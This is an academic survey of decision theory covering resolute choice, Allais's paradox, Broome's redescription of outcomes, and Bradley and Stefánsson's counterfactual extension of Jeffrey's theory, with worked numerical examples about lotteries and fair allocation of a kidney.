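In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different solution, called resolute choice. A person can make a plan and carry it out, even if she would have chosen differently at the same node without a plan. The resolute person turns the stranger down, gambles if she gets the chance, and is always £1 better off than the person who paid.

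Gustafsson argues that this sounds plausible only until someone explains how it works, and he examines six versions. In the most direct, she gambles even though she would now rather take the money, all things considered. He finds this irrational, because her preferences are supposed to include everything she cares about. She had a reason to plan on gambling, since the plan was better than what she would otherwise have faced at the start. But at the node, the alternative to gambling is £2400 for certain, which she prefers.

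Alternatively, making the plan might change her preferences, so that she wants to gamble when she reaches the node. She then escapes the charge, but only by giving up her original preferences, and the argument's conclusion was that she should give them up. If making the plan instead leaves her unable to do anything else, it's like handing the money to someone with instructions not to give it back. Gustafsson objects that people can usually still depart from a plan they have made, and that a way of binding oneself to the plan would be an extra option that isn't in the original tree. An exploiter could also attach a cost to that option.

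In two further versions, she desires to be steadfast. One treats this desire as a second-order preference that overrides her ordinary ones. Gustafsson replies that it belongs among her ordinary preferences, which leads to the other version, where "gambling as planned" and "gambling" are different outcomes. He objects that she has no reason to care about the difference. Her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply by the time she reaches the node, and caring about a plan for its own sake is like caring about a sunk cost. In the mildest version, she follows a plan only as long as she doesn't prefer to abandon it. She does prefer to abandon it at the node, so this version doesn't help.

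### Who begs the question

Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice mostly rest on the idea that an agent at a choice node should look only ahead. He acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on what people may rationally prefer, and that a purely formal decision theory would impose no such restriction. Hammond relies on the same idea when he tells the agent to choose as if the rest of the tree had never existed. This begs the question against someone who values risks already borne, because it assumes that those risks no longer count, which she disputes.

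Other people who make Allais's choices have no such answer. Someone who cares only about money and likes certainty may readily agree that a risk is irrelevant once it has passed. She learns from the decision tree that her ranking before the draw conflicts with her ranking after it, and that someone can make money from the difference. Hammond's argument therefore gives her a reason to reconsider her choices, which Samuelson's didn't.

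Hammond claims that nobody can rationally violate independence, and Machina replies by describing someone who violates it, keeps to her plans and loses no money. This reply would beg the question if it were meant to prove that past risks matter, but Machina needs much less than that. Whether it is reasonable to care about past risks can't be settled from the decision tree. McClennen's position is stronger in one respect, because he uses his opponents' own test of who ends up paying for nothing. But he still has to explain why his agent would act against what she wants at the node. Machina doesn't have this problem, since his agent wants to gamble.

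*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* traces the stalemate to unclarity about what a person's ends are. Suppose her ends include getting the lottery she likes best among those still open to her. Then she should take the £2400 at the node, and having preferred another plan at the start doesn't count against her. If her ends instead concern the lotteries she faced at the start, she should gamble, and she need not look only ahead. Each standard supports one of Hammond's requirements and undercuts the other. A person who cares about both kinds of lottery has to compromise between them, but she need not adopt preferences that would remove the conflict.

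The paper also considers the view that only outcomes are ends, and lotteries merely means to them. Paying the stranger is then a genuine failure, because it leaves her with less money whatever happens. But on this view her preference for certainty at the node has no special authority, so she may overrule it, gamble as planned and keep her £1. Defenders of expected utility can take some comfort in the fact that treating attitudes to lotteries as ends in themselves means giving up even the very modest principle that forbids choosing an option that turns out worse in every state of the world. Someone who wants strongly enough to know in advance what she will get could choose a small certain prize over a lottery whose every prize is bigger.

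Someone who takes past risks into account, as Machina recommends, can still follow through on a plan that she ranked below another at the start. Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, study people whose preferences at a node may depend on what could have happened elsewhere in the tree. They prove that every plan such a person would consistently carry out is also best by her initial preferences only if those preferences meet a further condition.

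Hammond can answer the example of the mother without giving up his requirements. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) favours defining consequences broadly enough that the shape of the tree no longer matters. If receiving something after a fair toss is a different consequence from receiving it as a favourite, the mother does not face the same choice after the toss as she did before it. But someone who makes Allais's choices can likewise treat "nothing, after turning down a sure £2400" as a separate consequence. That consequence can occur only in a tree that offers a sure £2400, whereas Hammond's proof requires that the same consequences can be put into trees of every shape.

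## The view that what might have been is part of the outcome

Hammond kept the axioms by counting "after a fair toss" as part of what the mother's child receives. Many philosophers would treat Allais's choices in the same way, keeping every axiom but giving winning nothing a lower utility when the person could have had £2400 for certain.

John Broome developed this redescription strategy in *Weighing Goods* (1991). As Bradley and Stefánsson report, he argued that if regret and fairness matter to a person, they belong in the description of her lotteries' outcomes.

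### Two ways of winning nothing

Let N stand for winning nothing after passing up a sure £2400. Of the four ticket lotteries, only L1 can lead to N, on ticket 1. Counting tickets as before, and removing the 66 on which L1 and L2 both pay £2400, preferring L2 to L1 now means that

u(N) + 33u(£2500) < 34u(£2400).

Preferring L3 to L4 still means that

34u(£2400) < u(£0) + 33u(£2500).

These lines contradicted each other when u(£0) appeared in both. Now they require only that N be sufficiently worse than £0. If each pound is worth one unit, 34 × 2400 − 33 × 2500 = −900, so N must be worth less than −900. If N is worth −1000, L1 is worth 2399 and L2 is worth 2400, while L3 and L4 are still worth 825 and 816. Someone with these utilities makes both of Allais's choices and maximises expected utility.

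She doesn't violate separability either, because L1 and L3 no longer match on ticket 1.

The kidney case works the same way. Suppose that simply giving the kidney to either Ann or Bob is worth 10, and that either of them getting it after a fair toss is worth 11. The toss is then worth ½ × 11 + ½ × 11 = 11, more than either outright gift. If the outcome included only who got the kidney, the toss would have to be worth the average of the two outright gifts, which is 10.

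### Risk as a consequence

In 1986 the philosopher Paul Weirich proposed that the risk a person takes with an option is one of the option's consequences. The risk is then part of every outcome, including the good ones. Someone who wins £2500 with L1 has also run a 1 in 100 risk of winning nothing. The careful passenger in the overtaking example valued the drive this way, judging the safe arrival to be worth less because the driving was reckless.

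L1 pays £9 more than L2 on average, so a person prefers L2 if avoiding L1's risk is worth more than £9 to her. L3 also pays £9 more than L4 on average, but the chances of winning nothing are 67% with L3 and 66% with L4, so she dislikes the two risks almost equally. The £9 is much less than the £900 that the explanation based on regret required, because she bears the risk whichever of the 100 tickets is drawn, but would feel the regret only if one particular ticket were drawn.

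As in the overtaking example, this would be double counting if the £9 were for the chance of winning nothing. So the £9 must be for something else, such as a dislike of being exposed to chance.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, develop the related idea that attitudes to risk are desires about how chances are distributed. They retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who won't swap his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he dislikes risk, but the gambler replies that he is used to risk and that extra copies are almost worthless to him. Standard theory represents a dislike of risk and a low value for extra copies by the same curve of diminishing utility, whereas a theory that includes desires about chances can represent them differently.

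### When zero is no longer zero

This repair may be too easy. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) quote objections that go back to the 1960s. Howard Raiffa objected in 1968 that the strategy has a drawback, since "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how consequences are interpreted, one can always make them satisfy the axioms, and the theory becomes empty.

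Any set of choices, however odd, can be described as maximising expected utility if we write into each outcome the full menu and the option that led to it. No outcome then occurs in two different choices, so we can give a utility of 1 to everything that could come from the option the person took, and 0 to everything that could come from the options she left. The same method makes the guest who leaves the last apple consistent. If "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, the small menu is no longer part of the large one, and contraction consistency doesn't apply.

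Broome's own example is Maurice, who is choosing between holidays. Offered Rome or staying at home, Maurice stays at home. Offered mountaineering or Rome, he goes to Rome. Offered mountaineering or staying at home, he goes mountaineering. This looks like a cycle. But Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and there is nothing cowardly about turning down Rome. He therefore has four outcomes to rank, from best to worst:

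1. staying at home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home, having turned down mountaineering

This order is transitive and fits all three choices.

Anyone could do the same with any choices. If we also split Rome and mountaineering according to what Maurice turned down, there are six outcomes, and each occurs in only one of the three choices. He could make those choices in eight ways. Two of the eight form a cycle and violate transitivity when there are three outcomes, but none does when there are six, so transitivity no longer rules out any of them.

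Redescription that stops earlier still has some content, because an outcome has to keep its value from one choice to the next. If N is worth −1000 in one choice, it must be worth −1000 in another. A person with that utility should give up a sure £2400 for a gamble on £2500 whenever her chance of winning is above 34/35, or about 97.1%. If she refuses at 98%, N as valued here doesn't explain her refusal, although so far nothing prevents her from splitting N again.

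### A rule for splitting outcomes

Broome's answer is that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His alternative lets us distinguish outcomes in any way, but requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless a difference between them justifies a preference.

Under either rule, Maurice's consistency depends on whether cowardice is a good reason to think worse of a holiday at home. If it is, he has the transitive ranking above. If it isn't, the two ways of staying at home have to rank equally and his preferences are cyclic again. Regret is painful, so it is presumably a good reason to rank outcomes differently, as is a patient's fair chance of a kidney. The day of the week of the draw normally would not be.

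This means that we have to judge what is worth caring about before we can tell whether someone has violated transitivity, and decision theory was supposed to leave that judgment to the person. Broome discusses the problem in terms of David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), an extreme Humean thinks that no preference or pattern of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about individual preferences but thinks that some patterns of them are irrational. Decision theorists who defend the axioms without judging people's aims are moderates.

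Moderates can't use Broome's rule, because it rules out a single preference between two ways of staying at home, regardless of what else Maurice prefers. But without some such rule they have to accept any pattern of choices, so Broome concludes that their position is untenable. He therefore openly relies on values, and argues that the axioms never constrained anyone's choices without them. The drawback is that two people who disagree about cowardice will also disagree about whether Maurice is consistent.

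The philosopher James Dreier would look at what Maurice cares about. If Maurice never thought about cowardice and just failed to notice the cycle, an excuse someone else invents for him doesn't make him consistent. Baccelli and Mongin prefer this approach to Broome's, but they doubt it works for Allais's choices. Maurice can easily tell us that he doesn't want to look like a coward. Someone who chose L2 may say that she would have regretted losing with L1, but we can't tell from that exactly which outcomes she distinguishes.

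A moderate Humean can also say that the options must be described before transitivity is applied to them. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) argues that standard theory assumes that the description of a problem contains everything relevant to the person. Maurice could then still violate transitivity. If he says beforehand that he cares only about where he goes, his three choices contradict what he said.

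Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all such restrictions. Suppose rationality requires someone to be indifferent between x and y, but she prefers x and pays to get it. Under Broome's rule, her utilities can't represent this preference, so she violates expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz replies that she is doing what she should, given what she wants, and that any fault is in the desire. He accepts that every behaviour then fits the theory, since someone's only goal could be to behave that way. He considers the dispute largely verbal, because economists want a utility function for material goods, from which they can derive laws of supply and demand, while philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals.

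Schwarz is right to separate a bad desire from a bad choice, but on his view the axioms become much less useful for criticizing choices. Savage could still correct himself, as he did, if he decided he cared only about the money, but nobody else could tell from his choices alone that he had made a mistake.

### Gambles that nobody could offer

Even a well-justified split creates a problem for Savage's theory, because of what Broome called the rectangular field assumption. If a table has a column for each state of the world, such as heads and tails, the theory requires a person to have preferences over every way of filling a row, with any outcome in any column. Measuring utilities depends on these preferences, much as the odds at which a driver would gamble on a crash determined the utility of waiting.

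Sums of money cause no difficulty, since a ticket can pay any amount. But suppose we put "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" under both heads and tails. Ann then gets the kidney however the coin lands, so the toss wasn't fair. If we instead put "Ann gets it outright" under heads and "Bob gets it outright" under tails, the coin decides, so neither gets it outright. Yet the argument from independence against the hospital's preference relied on mixing exactly those two outcomes.

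Regret has the same problem. If an option gives N on ticket 1 and £2500 on tickets 2–34, and the only alternative is L4, nobody can pass up a sure £2400, because L4 doesn't offer one. Weirich's outcomes don't fit into every row either, since no option can give "£2500, having run a 1 in 100 risk of nothing" for certain. There was a similar difficulty with decision trees in Hammond's proof.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, had already pointed out that standard theories require preferences over impossible gambles, such as one that gives fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin can determine the weather, but a person can at least imagine being offered this gamble, perhaps with the help of a magician. A fair toss that Ann was bound to win, however, is a contradiction, and it's hard to see what a preference about it would be.

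It helps a little to think of preferences as judgements about what is desirable rather than as choices. Nobody could offer Maurice a choice between his two ways of staying at home, but he can sensibly think one worse than the other. Thinking of preferences this way doesn't help when a row of the table describes something impossible.

Broome recommended a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatised. It combines prospects only with the word "or", and each prospect keeps the probability that the person gives it, so she never has to consider a coin that controls the weather. If she prefers a swim with cramp to no swim, then "a swim with cramp or no swim" has to rank between the two. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that redescription looks more promising in this theory. But the theory doesn't include the independence axiom, so it doesn't help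 anyone who adopted redescription to save that axiom.

### A separate label for each paradox

Redescription also does not explain the labels it adds. Baccelli and Mongin observe that the usual treatment of Allais's choices adds regret to one losing ticket and ignores the rest. A person who chose L2 might also regret missing £100 when ticket 20 comes up.

They therefore try to replace the label with a worked-out theory of regret. Under one such theory, people find the largest regret each option could cause and choose the option for which it is smallest. If regret is measured in pounds, they choose L2, because the most they could miss out on is £100. But the possible regrets, ticket by ticket, are the same in the second pair, so they also choose L4, and the theory fails to explain Allais's second choice. Other theories that compare lotteries ticket by ticket fail for the same reason. Theories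 of disappointment can explain both choices, but they violate the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither kind of theory can both explain the choices and preserve the principle.

A defender could include the exact amount of disappointment in each outcome. If the penalty for winning nothing is half the lottery's average payout, as in the earlier example, it would be 412.5 with L3 and 408 with L4. The two lotteries would then no longer give the same outcome on tickets 35–100, which saves the principle only because it no longer applies to this pair.

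Bradley and Stefánsson do not oppose redescription itself. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, note that Bradley's 2017 book largely endorses it. Bradley and Stefánsson object that Broome adds regret in one case and fairness in the other, as if the two had nothing in common except a violation of separability. They also think it is not enough to call one outcome fair and the other unfair, and want to know what about the coin toss makes it better for Ann to get the kidney that way.

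*Treating Broome Fairly* sets out Broome's theory of fairness, which requires us to treat people's equal claims to a good equally. This gives a partial answer. Ann and Bob have equal claims, and the hospital can't divide a kidney but can give them equal chances of it. The theory doesn't help with the tickets, because someone who regrets turning down £2400 need not have a claim against anybody. Yet both labels depend on what would have happened otherwise. Ann won the kidney fairly only if Bob would have got it had the coin landed the other way, and the person with ticket 1 passed up £2400 only if she would have had it had she chosen L2.

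## The view that facts and counterfactuals are valued together

Bradley and Stefánsson let people have attitudes to the conditionals that make an outcome "fair" or "regretted", instead of attaching those labels to the outcome. In their theory, a person can value both that Ann got the kidney and that Bob would have got it if the coin had landed tails. To work out how these attitudes should combine, they extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Broome had recommended because it doesn't require preferences over impossible gambles.

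### Jeffrey's rule

In Jeffrey's theory people value propositions, statements that could be true or false, such as "I overtake the lorry". Most propositions could be true in several ways. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of those ways, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. For a proposition A that could be true in the ways w₁, w₂ and so on,

Des(A) = Des(w₁) × Prob(w₁ given A) + Des(w₂) × Prob(w₂ given A) + …

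Overtaking on the blind bend has two possible outcomes, so its desirability is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, the same as its expected utility.

Jeffrey's theory and Savage's differ when an action changes the probabilities. Suppose a candidate can spend the evening before an interview studying or at the cinema. Getting the job is worth 20 to her either way. Missing it is worth 5 if she went to the cinema and 4 if she studied. Under separability, she should ignore the case in which she gets the job, since its value is the same either way, and choose the cinema because it is better if she misses the job. But if studying raises her chance of the job from 20% to 50%, Jeffrey's rule gives studying 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 and the cinema 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8. Savage avoids the problem by allowing only states whose probabilities don't depend on what the person does. Jeffrey doesn't need this restriction.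 He also doesn't need outcomes to include everything the person cares about, because the average is the same however finely we divide a proposition into possibilities.

The hospital's coin toss is a different problem, because the hospital can't affect how the coin lands. Jeffrey's rule seems to make the toss worth ½Des(ANN) + ½Des(BOB), which leads to the same contradiction as before. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that this formula leaves the coin out of the two possible outcomes, which are "Ann gets the kidney and a coin decided it" and "Bob gets the kidney and a coin decided it". Jeffrey's theory doesn't require the first to be exactly as desirable as Ann getting the kidney outright, so leaving out the coin already assumes ethical actualism.

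Bradley and Stefánsson use counterfactuals to explain why the results of a toss should be worth more. An ordinary conditional, such as "If the coin landed tails, Bob got the kidney", is useless to someone who knows that the coin landed heads. The fairness of the toss depends on what would have happened if it had landed tails. Jeffrey had looked for an account of counterfactuals that would fit his theory. In 1991 he admitted that he hadn't found one, and he expected the problem to be unsolvable.

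### Pairs of worlds

Philosophers often treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a world is one complete way things might be. Bradley and Stefánsson use pairs of worlds instead. The first world in a pair is the actual one, and the second is the one that would be actual under some supposition, such as that the coin lands the other way. If there are several suppositions, the pair becomes a longer list, with the actual world first and then one world for each supposition.

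The pairs fit into a table with a row for each actual world and a column for each counterfactual one. A statement about what happened picks out rows, and a statement about what would have happened picks out columns. A person can be confident about the rows and unsure about the columns. She may be almost certain that tomorrow's match will go ahead but have no idea whether it would go ahead if it rained.

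Each pair has a probability and a utility, and Jeffrey's rule applies to sets of pairs just as it does to sets of worlds. In the kidney example, suppose that it doesn't matter which patient gets the kidney, and that a pair is worth 1 if the loser would have won had the coin fallen the other way, and 0 if not.

| | Ann would have got it | Bob would have got it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets it | 0 | 1 |
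| Bob gets it | 1 | 0 |

If the hospital gives Ann the kidney outright, she would have got it however the coin landed, so the result is in the top left cell and worth 0. Giving it to Bob outright is also worth 0. If a fair coin decides, the result is equally likely to be in either of the other two cells, so the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The hospital that prefers the toss to both outright gifts is therefore choosing the option with the highest desirability. The earlier contradiction disappears because neither outright gift is a possible result of the toss.

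"Ann gets the kidney" no longer has a fixed value, because its value is an average over the top row. Someone who learns only that Ann got the kidney, and thinks it equally likely that a coin toss decided or that the hospital just picked her, would value the news at 0.5.

A concern for fairness can be outweighed by other considerations. Suppose the kidney would do Ann more good than Bob, so that every result in which she gets it is worth d more. Giving it to her outright is then worth d, and the toss is worth the average of 1 + d and 1, or 1 + d/2. The toss is better if d is less than 2 and worse if d is more than 2.

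In Allais's problem, the relevant counterfactuals are about what would have happened had the person chosen differently. Someone who chooses L1 and wins nothing could have had a guaranteed prize by choosing L2, but someone who chooses L3 and wins nothing had no guaranteed prize available. If winning nothing is sufficiently worse in the first case, she maximises desirability by choosing L2 over L1 and L3 over L4. The same addition to Jeffrey's theory therefore covers both problems.

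This treatment fits the ticket case less neatly than the kidney case, because L2 and L4 pay the same on ticket 1. If the counterfactual world included only what the other lottery would have paid, losing when the alternative was L1 would look the same as losing when it was L3. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore use a separate proposition that the person was guaranteed to win, and a guarantee depends on all the tickets that might have come up.

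### A promise to Bob

Including counterfactuals in the theory makes it easier to see why ethical actualism and separability are different requirements. Suppose the hospital has promised Bob the kidney if the coin lands tails. One observer cares only about whether the hospital would keep this promise, even if the coin lands heads and nobody ever finds out. Another cares only about fairness. However the coin lands, they assign the following values to the hospital's four possible plans.

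| On heads | On tails | Value to the observer who cares about the promise | Value to the observer who cares about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | 0 | 0 |
| Ann | Bob | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | Ann | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | Bob | 1 | 0 |

If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney under either of the first two plans. An ethical actualist should then value the two plans equally, but neither observer does.

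Under separability, anyone who prefers the second plan to the first must also prefer the fourth to the third, because in both comparisons the only difference is that Bob replaces Ann on tails. The observer who cares about the promise meets this requirement, but the one who cares about fairness doesn't. An observer can therefore satisfy separability while violating ethical actualism. We couldn't discover the violation from the first observer's ranking of the plans before the toss, since someone who just wanted Bob to have the kidney if tails came up would rank them the same way.

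Ethical actualism can also hold where separability fails. Bradley and Stefánsson's example is a prize in one of two boxes. Suppose a woman who cares only about the prize, which is worth 10, is about to open the first box. She thinks each box is equally likely to contain it, so her prospects are worth 5. Learning that she would win by opening the first box raises them by 5, and so does learning that she would win nothing by opening the second. But learning both raises them by only 5, because each implies the other. The counterfactual about the second box matters to her only as evidence about the first, so its value can't simply be added to the first's.

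A fuller description of outcomes can capture only part of why counterfactuals matter. Someone who eats at home may enjoy the meal less if she would have had a better one at the local restaurant. If we include her regret in the description of the evening, the restaurant makes no further difference to the evening's value. But counterfactuals may still provide evidence about what actually happens. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine a diner who hears that hygiene is very poor at a restaurant she didn't choose. If the one she chose has the same owner, this is bad news even if she cares only about her own dinner.

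### What expected utility adds

Bradley and Stefánsson next ask what would turn a Jeffrey desirability into an expected utility. An expected utility weights the value of each result, given the state in which it comes about, by the probability of that state. They prove that a desirability has this form if and only if three conditions hold:

- Separability: the desirabilities of what would happen in different states add up, counting from a zero set at the average over everything that might be true.
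- Ethical actualism: if a state doesn't come about, it doesn't matter what would have happened in it.
- Supposition independence: whether a state comes about has no bearing on the probability that a given result is or would be the case if it did.

Given Jeffrey's theory and the last condition, separability and ethical actualism are therefore necessary and sufficient for expected utility. The proof also assumes centring, the principle that if a supposition is true, the world that would be actual under it is the actual world. For example, if the coin did land heads, what would happen if it landed heads is what did happen.

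Bradley and Stefánsson find supposition independence fairly compelling. Their main objection is to what separability implies about a person's beliefs. Let X be a statement about what would happen under one supposition, and Y a statement about what would happen under another that is incompatible with it. By Jeffrey's rule,

Des(X) = Des(X and Y) × Prob(Y given X) + Des(X and not Y) × Prob(not Y given X).

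If desirabilities add up, we can replace Des(X and Y) with Des(X) + Des(Y), and do the same for "not Y". Subtracting Des(X) from both sides leaves

0 = Des(Y) × Prob(Y given X) + Des(not Y) × Prob(not Y given X).

Without any information about X, the same rule gives

0 = Des(Y) × Prob(Y) + Des(not Y) × Prob(not Y).

If Y and "not Y" differ in value, these averages can both be zero only if they use the same weights. So the probability of Y can't depend on X. A further step in the proof extends this result to cases where Y and "not Y" have the same value.

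It would be absurd to treat the counterfactuals about the two boxes as independent of each other. The woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she would win by opening the first box and a 50% chance that she would win by opening the second. If these were independent, there would be a 25% chance that she would win whichever box she opened, but only one box contains a prize. Expected utility, as Bradley and Stefánsson define it, also requires facts to be independent of counterfactuals. But someone who opens the first box and finds it empty can be sure that she would have won by opening the second.

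Game theorists also rely on this kind of dependence. To work out whether a player has made a certain move, they ask what would have happened to her if she hadn't. If the outcome would have been bad for her, they can reasonably become more confident that she made the move.

A defender of expected utility might reply that the boxes are a misleading example. Savage would treat the location of the prize as the state and opening a box as the act, so either box would be worth 5 even if no one believed that their contents were independent. The problem arises because Bradley and Stefánsson require the formula to hold however we divide up the possibilities, including by which box the woman opens. They consider a similar objection and call it half-true. A defender could restrict expected utility to fully described results, but these would still have to be independent of each other across incompatible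 suppositions. Restricting it to cases where counterfactuals don't affect the value of the facts would exclude the cases that Allais and Diamond raised.

Savage's treatment answers the example of the boxes, but it makes expected utility depend on a suitable choice of states. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to expected utility as a general account of rational preference than to its everyday use.

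### Is Jeffrey's theory the right starting point?

Mongin and Baccelli doubt that Jeffrey's theory can support this view. They are discussing Bradley's book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), which adds conditionals to the theory, but several of their objections also apply to Bradley and Stefánsson.

Ethan Bolker's theorem connects Jeffrey's theory to preferences. It shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a probability and a desirability, but the probability is usually not unique. Suppose two counterfactuals are independent, each has a 50% probability, and each adds 0.5 to the total value if true and subtracts 0.5 if false. As long as no desirability is below −1 or above 1, the theorem allows another description of the same preferences, in which each counterfactual has a probability of 62.5% and both are true with a probability of 37.5%, whereas independence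 would require about 39.1%. So whether the two counterfactuals are believed to be independent depends on which description we choose.

Mongin and Baccelli raise this problem about a formula in Bradley's book and suspect that it affects other results stated in terms of probability and desirability. One solution, proposed by James Joyce, is to start with both preferences and judgements of which propositions are more probable. Bradley includes this version in his book. Mongin and Baccelli object that it gives up the usual aim of deriving people's beliefs from their preferences alone.

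Bolker's theorem also applies only if every proposition can be divided further. The four-cell table doesn't meet this condition, although its numbers obey Jeffrey's rule. Mongin and Baccelli want assurance that the condition still holds once conditionals are added. They also object to requiring every proposition to have a probability above zero, since events with zero probability matter in game theory and in decisions that unfold over time.

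Another objection is that the view can be consistent with Allais's choices without explaining them. Mongin and Baccelli think regret and disappointment belong more naturally in a theory of how people evaluate outcomes than in the outcomes themselves. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that their explanation is partial, because they don't try to say why people care about what might have been.

Mongin and Baccelli also divide Allais's lotteries into two stages. If the tickets are divided this way, L1 and L3 both give a 34% chance of playing the same gamble for £2500. If the person doesn't get to play, L1 pays £2400 and L3 pays nothing. Suppose she plays and loses. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason for her to feel worse about losing if she started with L1, since "bygones are bygones". Bradley and Stefánsson need her to value the two losses differently. They can say that she turned down a guarantee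 when she chose L1, but this assumes, as Machina did and Hammond did not, that a risk can still matter after it has passed.

### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Another worry is that the simple version of the model always gives a definite answer to what would have happened, because each list contains exactly one world for each supposition. This is harmless when the supposition is that the coin landed tails, because the hospital's plan determines who would then get the kidney. But suppose the hospital gave the kidney to Ann without tossing a coin. If the coin is truly random, many people would say that there is no fact of the matter about whether Bob would have got it if there had been a toss. Bradley and Stefánsson note that a more general version of the model doesn't require a definite answer.

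Bradley and Stefánsson are also unsure about centring. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker assumed it in their accounts of counterfactuals. But if chance connects two events, the fact that both occurred doesn't obviously mean that the second had to follow from the first. Bradley and Stefánsson don't need centring to show that the hospital's preference maximises desirability, but their theorem about expected utility depends on it.

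Even if every counterfactual is either true or false, nobody observes both worlds in a pair. The probabilities of the pairs define a coupling between the results of different options. A person who chooses one of two independent lotteries can find out what she won, and perhaps how often the other lottery pays, but not necessarily what it would have paid her. If she values her result by comparing it with what the other lottery would have paid, her preferences will depend on beliefs she may be unable to check.

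### What the theory still forbids

Bradley and Stefánsson's theory can accommodate both regret and fairness, but it still constrains preferences. They must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two further axioms of Bolker's.

The first axiom is averaging. If two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" can't be better than the better of them or worse than the worse. The second, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally probable. The test joins each of them, using "or", to a third proposition that is incompatible with both and better or worse than they are. Impartiality requires that if the results are equally desirable with one such third proposition, they are equally desirable with any other. Mongin and Baccelli regard averaging as fairly modest, but say the only justification for impartiality is that the theorem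 needs it, which Bolker and Jeffrey more or less admitted.

Averaging rules out some of the preferences in earlier examples. Suppose someone prefers the toss to both outright gifts, but thinks that once Ann or Bob has the kidney, it makes no difference that a coin decided it. To this person the toss is better than either of its outcomes, which is inconsistent with averaging. Averaging also rules out Allais's choices for someone who likes certainty but otherwise cares only about the money she ends up with. Under averaging, she could make those choices only if the certainty, or its absence, affected the value of some result.

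The theory constrains rankings of complete plans much less. "Ann on heads and Bob on tails" specifies what would happen in each case, so no pair of worlds that fits this plan fits any of the other three. We can therefore change the values of its pairs without changing the values of the other plans. Any complete and transitive ranking of the four is possible, including one that puts this plan first and the equally fair "Bob on heads and Ann on tails" last. The theory adds constraints only when we also evaluate each result, or the prospect of having one plan or another without knowing which.

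Bradley and Stefánsson can fairly deny that their theory is empty, but it drops nearly all the constraints that independence places on choices between plans. Anyone who wants to call a particular ranking unreasonable will usually have to argue about what is worth caring about.

*Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (Bradley 2022) is a reply to critics of the book. It discusses the semantics of conditionals and the use of people's attitudes to chances in telling prospects apart.

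### Fair chances

The theory also has a moral version, which Stefánsson proposed in a doctoral thesis, *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation* (2014), and called modal consequentialism. Like a utilitarian, a modal consequentialist judges what to do by how good the results are, but holds that the value of what happens often depends on what could have happened. Stefánsson argues in the thesis that this fits some deeply held moral intuitions better than classical utilitarianism or welfare economics. Others had already defended forms of modal consequentialism. In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, Stefánsson (2015) claims that the extended version of Jeffrey's theory has the advantage of being able to represent explicitly how the value of an actual outcome depends on a counterfactual one.

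The table of zeros and ones is too crude to fully capture fair chances because it leaves out how likely each person was to win. Suppose the hospital uses a coin that gives Ann the kidney 99 times in 100. Whoever loses would have won had the coin fallen the other way, so every possible result is worth 1 in the table, and the biased toss counts as equal to a fair one. To distinguish them, we need to consider how likely the loser was to win, as well as whether they could have won. One could divide the toss into 100 tickets and count those on which Bob would have got the kidney.

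Stefánsson and Bradley, in their work on risk aversion, suggest that people can also value chances directly, by having desires about propositions such as "Bob has a 50% chance of the kidney". In this framework, standard theory adds the assumption that a lottery's value is the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their chances. This assumption implies what they call chance neutrality, which means that once we know a fully described outcome has come about, it no longer matters how likely it was. If Ann has the kidney, a chance-neutral person is indifferent to whether Bob had a 50% or a 1% chance of it.

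Stefánsson and Bradley deny that rationality requires this neutrality, because it concerns what people may value rather than whether their values are consistent. They also find the assumption about averages too strict. They cite the economist Matthew Rabin's calculation about someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever her wealth is below $300,000. Under standard theory, when her wealth is $290,000, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion.

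The distribution of chances can matter even without a lottery. Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* argues that it is better to raise the survival chance of whichever of two people is more likely to die, if they are otherwise alike in every morally relevant way. Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of surviving and another an 80% chance, and a doctor can add ten percentage points to either. The expected number of survivors rises from 1 to 1.1 either way, but Stefánsson would have the doctor help the first patient. According to Stefánsson, standard theories that assess only how people's lives turn out can't support judgements like this, even if they give priority to the worse off.

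Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that worries about abandoning one's plans, familiar from debates about risk, also apply to preferences for fairness. Valuing pairs of worlds suggests why Machina's mother should keep to her plan. Once the coin has landed, giving the item to the winner is worth 1, because the other child would have got it had the coin fallen the other way. Another toss could do no better, so she has no reason to make one. But the plan is worth carrying out only because an outcome that is no longer possible still counts, which Hammond's first requirement rules out.

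## The view that the axioms should give way

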